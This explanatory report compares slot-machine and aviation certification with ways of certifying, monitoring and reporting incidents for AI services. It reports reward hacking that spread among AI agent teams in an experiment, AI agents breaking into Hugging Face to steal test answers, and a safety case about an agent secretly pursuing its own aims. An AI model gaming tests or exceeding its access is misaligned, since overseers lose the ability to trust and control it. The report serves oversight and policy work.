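The programmers who made the symbol lists faster meant to leave the game's behaviour unchanged, but only a test can show that they succeeded. The bonus correction shows that the first certification can miss a rare fault. The Commission tells operators not to answer complaints simply by saying that a game passed its tests, because testing can miss errors.

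An update to a shared RNG or game server can affect hundreds of games, so the operator must have a sample retested that includes every type and generation of game. If an existing game moves to a new channel, such as a mobile app, the laboratory usually needs to test only what the player sees. A new version of a third-party web browser generally needs no outside testing.

Operators classify their own updates, in consultation with their laboratories, and they have a reason to prefer "minor", since outside testing takes time and money. An annual audit therefore checks whether a random sample of updates was classified correctly, according to the Gambling Commission's *Annual games testing*. Suppose an operator makes 200 updates in a year and misclassifies five. An auditor who checks 20 has a 41% chance of finding at least one. That chance is enough to discourage routine abuse, but the audit will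 often miss a single bad decision.

The GLI-19 draft, which GLI (2026) has published for comment, does not itself specify which changes need testing. If a regulator has adopted a change management program, that program determines which ones do, and the amount of testing depends on the nature, extent and potential impact of the changes. GLI's own program classifies changes as no, low or high impact. Two regulators that use the same standard may therefore require different tests after the same update.

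Nevada's approach is easier to apply because anyone can see whether a control program has changed. The British approach avoids unnecessary tests, but someone has to predict what a change will do. A reviewer can usually do that for a slot game by reading its code, but developers often cannot predict the effects of even a small change to a language model.

### The parts of an AI service

A certificate for an AI service would have to cover much more than the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Changes to other parts of the service can alter its failure rate greatly:

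| Part | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hashes of the files, plus the software and numerical precision used to run them | They determine how likely each possible answer is |
| System prompt | The full text | The prompt on Anthropic's chatbot site made Fable 5.1 much less likely to help with harmful requests |
| Filters | Their own weights, their thresholds and what happens when they act | Detectors made attacks on Fable 5.1 succeed much less often |
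| Tools | Versions and permissions | An agent that can send email can leak secrets |
| Sampling settings | How random the choice of words is, and how long the model reasons | Switching on reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to attack through conversation |
| Routing | Which requests go to which model, and the version of each model | A filter sent Fable 5.1's requests to an older model that was easier to manipulate |

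A developer could calculate a hash for each part of the system, put the hashes in a list, and hash the list. If any part changed, the final hash would change too. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes a little over eight minutes. This method can't verify that a tool such as web search stays the same, though, because the pages it finds keep changing.

In August 2025, some users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse, although Anthropic had not replaced the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three separate faults.

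One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. A second fault, a configuration error on other servers, made models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which exposed a hidden compiler bug. Anthropic's usual evaluations had not picked up the decline users were reporting.

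A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Hashes of the configuration files and server software would have shown that something had changed, but not that the change was harmful. The engineers had made most of these changes deliberately and expected them to be harmless, as the British programmers had with their faster symbol lists.

Those faults mostly reduced the quality of answers, but a change outside the weights can do worse damage. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions, which were active for about 16 hours, told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

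Hashing also requires access to the developer's servers, which customers and most inspectors don't have. An outsider who has a trusted copy of the model can instead compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The method is useful for finding common substitutions, such as a compressed model, but it would almost certainly miss a change that affects only one prompt in a billion.

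### How regulators treat changing AI

The EU's AI Act has an equivalent of the British major update, called a "substantial modification". This is a change to an AI system already on the market that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after such a change. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the original provider's duties.

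The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in advance in the original assessment and technical documentation.

The EU agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For many high-risk uses, the provider will carry out the assessment itself, so it will also be the first to judge whether a change is substantial. Like a British games operator, it will be tempted to decide that the change isn't substantial.

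The European Commission uses a different test for general-purpose models. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider of the new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, because a developer can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

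The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes along with the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

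A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes each intended change, sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release an update without a new application, but only if the update is described in the plan and passes the agreed tests.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software tells medical staff without specialist training how to move the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA noted in its 2021 action plan for AI that the maker had used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications.

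This works well for a device with a narrow task, because the manufacturer can define a good result in advance. For example, a plan might require a new version to produce usable images in at least 95% of cases, which is an expected rate that can be measured fairly well with a few hundred patients. A similar plan for a chatbot could require a new version to make no more errors than the old one on a fixed set of questions, but the new version might pass and still be much easier to attack. The plan would also have to include fresh attacks with a stated budget, and an agreed response if they succeed.

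### The cost of freezing a version

Slow approval has a commercial cost. Casino companies used to launch new games in Nevada last because its approval process was too complicated, according to The Nevada Independent's *New Nevada gaming board chairman knows the importance of getting technology OK'd*. The Board's chair, Mike Dreitzer, who had run a gaming equipment company, changed the laboratory's procedures to speed up approvals. Britain reformed the testing of game updates in 2016, according to RPC's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* (2017), an opinion from the committee that reviews the costs of British regulation.

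A delay matters more when the update repairs a dangerous fault. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot leads to five harmful answers a day, and fully retesting the repair takes 30 days. Waiting for the retest would allow 150 harmful answers. Releasing the repair untested avoids them, but it may introduce a new fault that causes, say, 1,000 harmful answers before anyone notices. If the chance of that is 2%, releasing untested leads to 20 harmful answers on average, and the developer should release the repair at once. If the chance is above 15%, waiting is better.

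The chair of the Nevada Gaming Control Board can orally approve a modification that is necessary to prevent cheating or malfunction, and the manufacturer has 15 days to submit the written request. A manufacturer that learns that an approved device no longer meets the requirements must tell the Board within three business days. The Board can therefore allow an urgent repair and still keep a record of what has changed.

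For AI services, it would make sense to treat repairs that only switch something off differently from repairs that change the model. When IGT learned of the Game King bug, it told casinos to disable Double Up long before it could replace the programs. An AI developer can likewise withdraw a tool or return to an earlier version that already passed its tests, usually within minutes. Retraining the model to refuse a new kind of attack is riskier, because it may change answers to unrelated questions.

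But even a new filter can create a weakness, as the one in Fable 5.1 did. A developer that releases an emergency repair should keep the previous version ready and run the missing tests, including attacks on the whole service, by a fixed deadline.

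## How is drift noticed after certification?

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour or use after certification that makes its certified figures unreliable. It can happen even if every hash still matches, so someone has to keep measuring results after release to notice it.

### Live monitoring in Britain

Online gambling operators licensed in Britain have had to monitor their games' return to player (RTP) since 1 September 2016. According to the Gambling Commission, testing can miss a fault in a game's design, programming or operation, and the game may then pay too much or too little. Operators already had a reason to look for overpayments, which cost them money, but underpayments cost only the players. The law firm Woods Whur reports that when the Commission consulted on the new rules, it was concerned that some operators were not monitoring underpayments adequately.

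Monitoring can also catch an update that an operator wrongly classed as minor and released without outside testing.

The operator checks whether the game's measured return to player (RTP) lies within the tolerance band. Measuring once a month may not be often enough for a popular game, so the Gambling Commission suggests measuring the previous 30 days of play every day. An operator can also run a 90-day window alongside the 30-day one, or measure after a fixed number of plays.

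The length of the window matters because old results dilute new ones. Take a game with 400,000 plays a month and a volatility of 5.6, and an update that lowers its true RTP. The table shows how long it takes for the expected result to leave the band:

| Period measured | Tolerance | RTP falls by 5 points | RTP falls by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | ±1.74 points | 10 days | Stays inside |
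| Last 90 days | ±1.00 points | 18 days | 60 days |
| Everything since launch two years earlier | ±0.35 points at first | 53 days | 193 days |

The short window is best for large faults and the 90-day window for small ones. The smaller fault would still fall outside the 30-day band by chance in about 40% of months.

Chance also causes false alarms. An operator that measures 500 sound games once a month at 95% confidence should expect about 25 failures a month, or five at 99%. Repeated failures are better evidence of a fault, but only if the measurement windows don't overlap. At 95%, only about one of the 500 games would fail in both of two given months by chance. But today's 30-day window shares 29 days with yesterday's, so one jackpot can keep a sound game outside its band for weeks. If an investigation confirms an error, the operator must report it to the Commission as a "key event".

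### Measuring parts of a game separately

The Commission tells operators not to combine so much data that errors disappear in the total. It has seen errors that existed only in the mobile versions of older games. If phones account for 10% of the 400,000 plays and the phone version pays 10 points too little, the overall RTP falls by only 1 point and the game will probably pass. Measuring the 40,000 phone plays separately will probably reveal the fault, because the band for that many plays is ±5.5 points.

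Bonus features can hide faults in the same way. Suppose a double-or-nothing gamble should offer even odds but gives players only a 48% chance of winning, and players gamble winnings equal to 10% of all stakes. The overall RTP falls by 0.4 points, well within the monthly band. But in 10,000 gambles, a fair feature should produce 5,000 wins, give or take about 100, and the faulty one would produce about 4,800.

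Each extra measurement adds a chance of a false alarm. An operator that separates four stake levels, three device types and the base game from the bonus has 24 results to check. If the results are independent and each is checked at 95% confidence, a game with no fault has a 71% chance of failing at least one check. It therefore makes sense to separate only the parts where a fault is plausible, such as versions with different code, and to investigate a single failure before withdrawing the game.

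### Nevada's automatic stop

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standards require automatic payback checks on gaming machines that involve skill. For each paytable in use, the machine must calculate its actual payback every 10,000 games. If three successive results each differ from the theoretical payback by more than 4 percentage points, the machine must stop until someone resolves the error.

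The limit is 4 points for every game, whatever its volatility. The standards don't specify whether each calculation covers only the latest 10,000 games or all games so far. If it covers only the latest 10,000, a game with a volatility of 5.6 has a standard deviation of

5.6 / √10,000 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

A gap of 4 points is then only about 0.71 standard deviations, and a sound game will exceed it about 47.5% of the time. The chance of three such results in a row is

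0.475³ ≈ 0.11

A sound game would therefore fail all three calculations in any given set about 11% of the time. On average, it would stop after about 16 calculations, or 160,000 games. The rule works much better for games with smaller prizes. At a volatility of 2, the chance of three failures in a row is about 1 in 10,000.

If each calculation covers all games so far, false alarms become very rare after enough play, but detection becomes slow. If a machine's payback jumped by 10 percentage points after a million normal games, its cumulative payback would be off by more than 4 points only after about 667,000 more games. A rolling window longer than 10,000 games, with a limit based on the game's volatility, would avoid both false alarms and slow detection.

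### Faults that monitoring misses

A rare fault can cost a lot without moving the average much. Suppose a fault makes the game pay 5,000 stakes once in a million plays. It raises the RTP by 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.5 percentage points. At a volatility of 5.6, the tolerance band narrows to ±0.5 points when

1.96 × 5.6 / √n = 0.005

which gives n ≈ 4.8 million plays. For a game with 400,000 plays a month, that takes a year, during which the fault pays out about 24,000 stakes. Even then, the measurement has only about an even chance of flagging the game.

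The rolling windows never become that precise, because the 30-day window holds only 400,000 plays and the 90-day window 1.2 million. One faulty payment raises the 30-day RTP by 1.25 points, but the RTP stays inside the band if the other results are average.

A much simpler check could catch the first faulty payment by comparing each payment with the largest prize in the design. If that prize is 1,000 stakes, a payment of 5,000 is an error, and the operator can hold it for review. A missing prize is harder to notice because no single play looks wrong. If a game should pay a certain prize once in a million plays, then by the rule of three it takes about 3 million plays without the prize to show, at 95% confidence, that it is rarer than designed.

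### Changed users, surroundings and attackers

An AI service can drift even if its software stays the same, because its users, its surroundings or its attackers may change.

New users can bring a different mix of requests. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 medical questions and 1 in 100,000 other questions. If medical questions grow from 1% to 10% of its traffic, the overall rate of harmful answers rises from about 20 to 109 per million. A developer that has measured the two rates separately can recalculate the average from the new mix without further tests. This doesn't work for subjects that the original tests left out.

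A model's surroundings include the documents it reads, the tools it can use and the other agents it works with. When these change, the failure rate on each kind of request may change too, so the developer has to test the model again rather than reweight the old results to match a new mix of requests.

A new jailbreak can spread within a day, long before a 30-day average changes much. Attackers can also adapt to the monitoring. The slot players from St Petersburg tried to keep their winnings below $1,000 a machine, and someone misusing a model can similarly split a harmful task among many accounts.

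### When agents work in groups

Rates measured on single agents can be badly wrong for groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In the main experiments, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer the test required.

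Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put copies of the same model, with unchanged weights, in teams of 4 or 16, where each agent could read its teammates' earlier programs and see whether the system had accepted them. The share of agents who cheated was 94% among those who saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, before there was any work to read, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Single agents who received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it, and with no earlier work to read, cheated in 4 of 68. Examples had a large separate effect, as adding one accepted cheat to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

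Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. These agents may have learned a working method from the rejected code, even though the reviewer had not approved it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share at 12%. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

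Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Single-agent results therefore held in groups for one model but failed badly for others, and a certifier would have to test each model in a group to find out whether its results hold. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often groups in ordinary use start cheating.

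An operator who monitored performance by counting accepted programs would have missed the problem. Only cheats could pass the faulty test, so more cheating would have looked like better performance by the agents.

### Why harm is harder to meter than payouts

An online casino's database records the stake and prize for every play, so anyone with access can calculate the RTP, the share of stakes paid back as prizes. An AI service's logs record what the model wrote or did, but usually not the harm that followed. A health chatbot's log contains its advice, but not whether the user followed it and became ill a month later. The victim may not be a user, for example if a criminal used a chatbot to write a fraudulent email.

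A developer could use another model to screen every conversation. But suppose 10 conversations in 10 million lead to severe harm, and the screen wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Even if the screen catches all 10, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

Reviewing a random sample takes much less work and gives a good estimate of common failures. If reviewers check 10,000 conversations and the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, they will find about 200 errors instead of 100. But the sample has only a 1% chance of including any of the 10 severe cases. Reviewers can improve their chances if they know which kinds of conversation are likely to contain severe cases. If all 10 cases are among 100,000 conversations about chemistry, a sample of 10,000 from that group has a 65% chance of including at least one.

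User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The Gambling Commission finds that game faults often come to light through complaints, and tells operators to pay particular attention to games that attract an unusual number of them. Users also noticed the decline in Claude's answers in August 2025, which Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed. But a user may not recognise a wrong answer, and a criminal who gets useful instructions has no reason to complain. Reports also fail when staff don't take them seriously, as happened when John Kane told a casino attendant about his first impossible jackpot.

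An incident report describes one serious event and its causes. It can reveal a kind of failure that no sample contained, but it doesn't show how common that failure is. A developer therefore needs samples to track common errors, and reports from users and investigators to find rare ones.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". The reporting duties apply to every "frontier developer", not only to large companies. In New York, that means anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The texts at Counsel Stack and in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) set out the following duties:

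| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
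| Reports from the public | Allowed, and the state may review them | Allowed, and the state may review them |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The New York duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Both states exempt developers' reports from public records laws, so outsiders will have to rely mainly on the summaries.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds:

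- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

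Only deception can count without any actual harm. The National Law Review describes California's definition in similar terms.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much this can leave out. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on its models were responsible and had broken in during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to the local news site Mission Local, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that they had coordinated through message boards without human involvement.

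An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it because the victim and the developer chose to disclose it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

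British gambling operators have a broader duty to report any confirmed error in a game's performance, even if the losses are small. Requiring a report for every wrong answer from a chatbot would overwhelm regulators. But an attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents is rare and serious enough to report even if nobody is hurt. Regulators need to learn from such cases before a similar failure causes a disaster.

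The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that looks less carefully may have less to report. The reporting sections of the two state laws don't say how closely a developer must monitor its models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and others a clear way to report incidents. They must also notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

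### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a developer that screens every conversation for harm has to process these details. In the earlier example, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 10 harmful ones. Hackers might steal the flagged conversations, or a government might demand them. Users who expect someone to read their questions may also stop asking about subjects such as overdoses, where a good answer could save a life. Gambling operators have an easier task because they can calculate RTP without knowing who placed the bets.

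Wide monitoring may also miss the people it is meant to catch, because a criminal can run an openly available model on a private computer instead. Ordinary users of the monitored service still lose their privacy.

The privacy objection is strong when a developer wants to read large numbers of conversations to measure common errors, because a sample of 10,000 from 10 million does that well and leaves 99.9% of conversations unread. It is weaker against automated screening for a few extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, because a small sample would almost certainly miss them. The developer can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the relevant passages and deleting false alarms promptly. But it should keep records of confirmed incidents, since investigators may need them years later, as they needed Wisconsin's old lottery computer.

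## What would a certificate against rare, serious harm have to state?

A certificate against rare, serious harm would have to name the harm, grade its severity, and set a limit that becomes stricter as severity rises. Aviation regulators already set limits this way. Monitoring can show that a system has drifted only if its certificate was specific enough to compare with the new results.

### Severity and probability in aviation

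The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures into five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
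| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The worst failures must be a million times rarer than minor ones. The FAA doesn't require manufacturers to calculate a probability for minor failures, because it regards ordinary industry practice as good enough.

These limits are averages, but the FAA restricts what a manufacturer can average over. Suppose a fault is dangerous only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a five-hour flight, that is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would meet the limit for a catastrophic failure. But the FAA has the manufacturer divide by one hour regardless of flight length, so the fault exceeds the limit. An AI developer can similarly get a low failure rate by averaging failures on dangerous questions over millions of harmless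 conversations.

Catastrophic failures must have a low probability, and no single failure must be able to cause one. The only exception is a single failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue for that exception. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the binding regulation behind this guidance.

Aircraft therefore have backups, which help only if they fail independently. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures have a shared cause that disables both channels, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the limit allows. When a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as one failure. By that standard,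 using a second copy of a language model to check the first adds little protection.

A backup can also break without anyone noticing. Manufacturers must eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. For the rest, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed is no more than 1 in 1,000.

Because testing can't confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the FAA accepts "development assurance" for complex systems. The manufacturer writes down all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them and stops faults from spreading. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. The same method suits the ordinary software around an AI model, but it suits the model itself much less well because training doesn't start from a list of requirements that an engineer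 could trace to particular weights.

Aviation's probabilities also leave out attackers. In the definitions published by Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, outside events include lightning and bird strikes but exclude sabotage. An AI agent that strangers can send messages to needs a separate measure for attacks.

### Safety cases

A table of limits doesn't show that a particular system meets them, so in many industries the manufacturer writes a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the first formal safety cases were for Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

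*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* classifies several kinds of argument that AI developers can use. One is that the design restricts what the system can do. Another is that the system is no worse than a baseline, such as a person doing the same job.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) presents a safety case for an AI system that novices might try to misuse, starting from an attack by a red team. The result applies to real use only if the red team is at least as dangerous as the people it represents. The evidence that it is this dangerous is that the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and gives them at least as much information as a novice would have. The developer also doesn't train the model on their queries, except to repair the weaknesses they find, so the safeguards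 can't simply learn to recognise these particular attackers.

The next step uses an "uplift model" to convert the red team's results into an estimate of harm. Uplift is the extra ability that the AI gives to someone who misuses it. Experts on the threat estimate the model's parameters, and the case includes the claim that their estimates are conservative. This is probably the weakest step. A simple model might multiply four numbers: how many people try, what share of them persist, how likely the AI's help is to make the difference, and how much harm each success does. If the experts set each number too low by a factor of three, the estimate will be too low by a factor of 81. The red team can't correct this, because its work doesn't measure how many people want to do harm.

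The case also covers the possibility that safeguards suddenly stop working. Its argument is that the risk would stay below the threshold because the developer would correct the deployment within a month. That depends on the harm being slow enough to interrupt.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people, but the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. One challenge to the plan for taking the agent out of service concerned code in shipped products, because switching off the agent does not affect the robots that customers are already using.

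### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for an AI agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. The shop and all the figures are invented. On an ordinary day the agent receives 1,000 requests and pays 600 refunds averaging £40, or £24,000 in total.

| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm | Refunds that the shop's policy does not allow |
| Severity | Minor: one wrongful refund. Serious: more than £50,000 of wrongful refunds in a day |
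| Covered uses | Typed requests in English from signed-in customers, up to 1,200 a day |
| Ordinary failure rate | 30 wrongful refunds in 20,000 requests, or 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.10% to 0.21%) |
| Attack result | At least one wrongful refund in 9 of 60 scenarios (15%), from 21 of 3,000 attempts (0.7%) |
| Attacker budget | Five experienced testers, 200 hours in total, 50 attempts per scenario, with customer accounts and the written refund policy but no access to the code |
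| Hard spending cap | £150 per refund, £40,000 a day and £200,000 a week, for all copies of the agent together. The payment provider separately blocks refunds above £50,000 a day |
| Covered version | Release 4.2, with one hash for the model, system prompt, filters, tools and settings |
| Expiry | 31 August 2027, six months after issue |
| Suspension | Any change to the hash, a day on which refunds reach the cap, a refund above £150, a newly published attack that works on the agent, or 8 or more wrongful refunds in a monthly sample of 2,000 requests |
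| Not covered | Leaks of customers' data, bad advice, and refusals of valid refunds |

The ordinary failure rate comes from a 20-day trial in which staff checked every refund before the shop paid it. The trial provides enough data to estimate the minor harm. At £40 per wrongful refund, the shop should expect to lose about £60 a day, and the upper end of the interval is only about £86 a day.

The trial provides almost no evidence about the serious harm. After 20 days without a serious loss, the 95% upper limit on the share of days with such a loss is about 14%. The certificate therefore relies on the caps to limit that harm, and the shop needs a proof that its refund software enforces them, like the proof for the bill-paying program.

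The daily cap has to be above £24,000 because it counts every refund. It can't count only wrongful refunds, because software that could identify those would not pay them. When the agent reaches the cap, staff take over, so an attacker can't stop honest customers from getting refunds by using up the cap.

Without the weekly cap, the agent could pay £280,000 in seven days. The weekly cap reduces this to £200,000. If honest customers receive their usual £168,000, a patient thief can take at most £32,000 before the agent stops.

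The payment provider's limit follows aviation's rule on single failures. If a bug disables the shop's cap, the provider's limit still prevents a serious loss, as long as the same bug can't disable both. The shop also has to notice when its own cap has broken. If the cap breaks once in 10,000 days on average and the shop tests it every day, the failure rate multiplied by the time a failure can go unnoticed is 1 in 10,000, well within the FAA's criterion. With one test a year, it would be about 1 in 27.

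The attack result shows why the shop needs both a cap and a red team. The testers spent about 22 hours on each scenario they defeated, and one success pays at most £150, so an equally skilled thief would earn less than £7 an hour. But a thief who finds a repeatable method could collect 266 refunds in a day before reaching the cap. The shop should repair the nine weaknesses and repeat the attack, even though the cap prevents a serious loss.

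The threshold of eight wrongful refunds in the monthly sample is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the error rate. At the certified rate of 0.15%, a sample of 2,000 contains three wrongful refunds on average and has about a 1.2% chance of containing eight or more, so false alarms would suspend a sound agent about once in seven years. If the true rate rose to 0.6%, each monthly sample would have a 91% chance of triggering a suspension.

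### What the law requires now

In the EU, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* now applies the requirements from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for changing the dates.

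The listed fields include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only issues refunds for a shop probably falls outside them, so the shop wouldn't need a certificate.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who assesses a system. For most of the listed fields, the provider assesses its own system. In biometrics, such as face recognition, a provider that has fully applied the official standards can either assess the system itself or use a "notified body", a government-approved outside assessor. If the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them, it must use a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the existing procedure for that product.

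A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process under the rules reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*), but those thresholds only have to suit the system's purpose.

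The accuracy and security requirements on the European Commission's *Article 15* page are similarly open-ended. A provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it as resilient as possible to faults, and protect it against attackers, including people who design inputs to cause mistakes. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, attacker budget or limit on the worst loss. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

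Like New York's law, Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents. It also requires them to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. From 1 January 2028, each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

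The audit report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It doesn't have to include a failure rate, a worst-case bound or the results of an attack on the model. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess its safeguards, so an auditor may check whether a promised red-team test took place, but the developer decides what to promise. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a move from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. That is useful, but a company can follow its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

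The auditor can see unredacted material, but the public and the state receive a redacted report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. It also reports that two federal legislators have released a discussion draft of a national AI bill, and that independent audits are under consideration at the federal level too.

| | Average evidence | Worst-case evidence | Adversarial evidence |
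|---|---|---|---|
| Sample certificate | Failure rate with a confidence interval | Proof of the spending caps | Attack result with its budget |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Declared accuracy, and tests against thresholds the provider sets | None | Resilience to attack, with no stated budget or pass mark |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | None | Only what the developer's framework promises |

Neither law requires as much as the sample certificate includes, although the EU's comes closer. A European provider could meet the EU's requirements with equally detailed evidence, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it, but the text of the Act doesn't require it.

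### Objections to certifying AI

There may well be no language model that could pass a strict worst-case test, since UK AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. But the sample certificate allows for a model that sometimes fails. Attackers defeated the agent in nine scenarios, and the certificate relies on ordinary software to limit the loss. Aircraft designers likewise assume that parts will fail and design the aircraft to survive.

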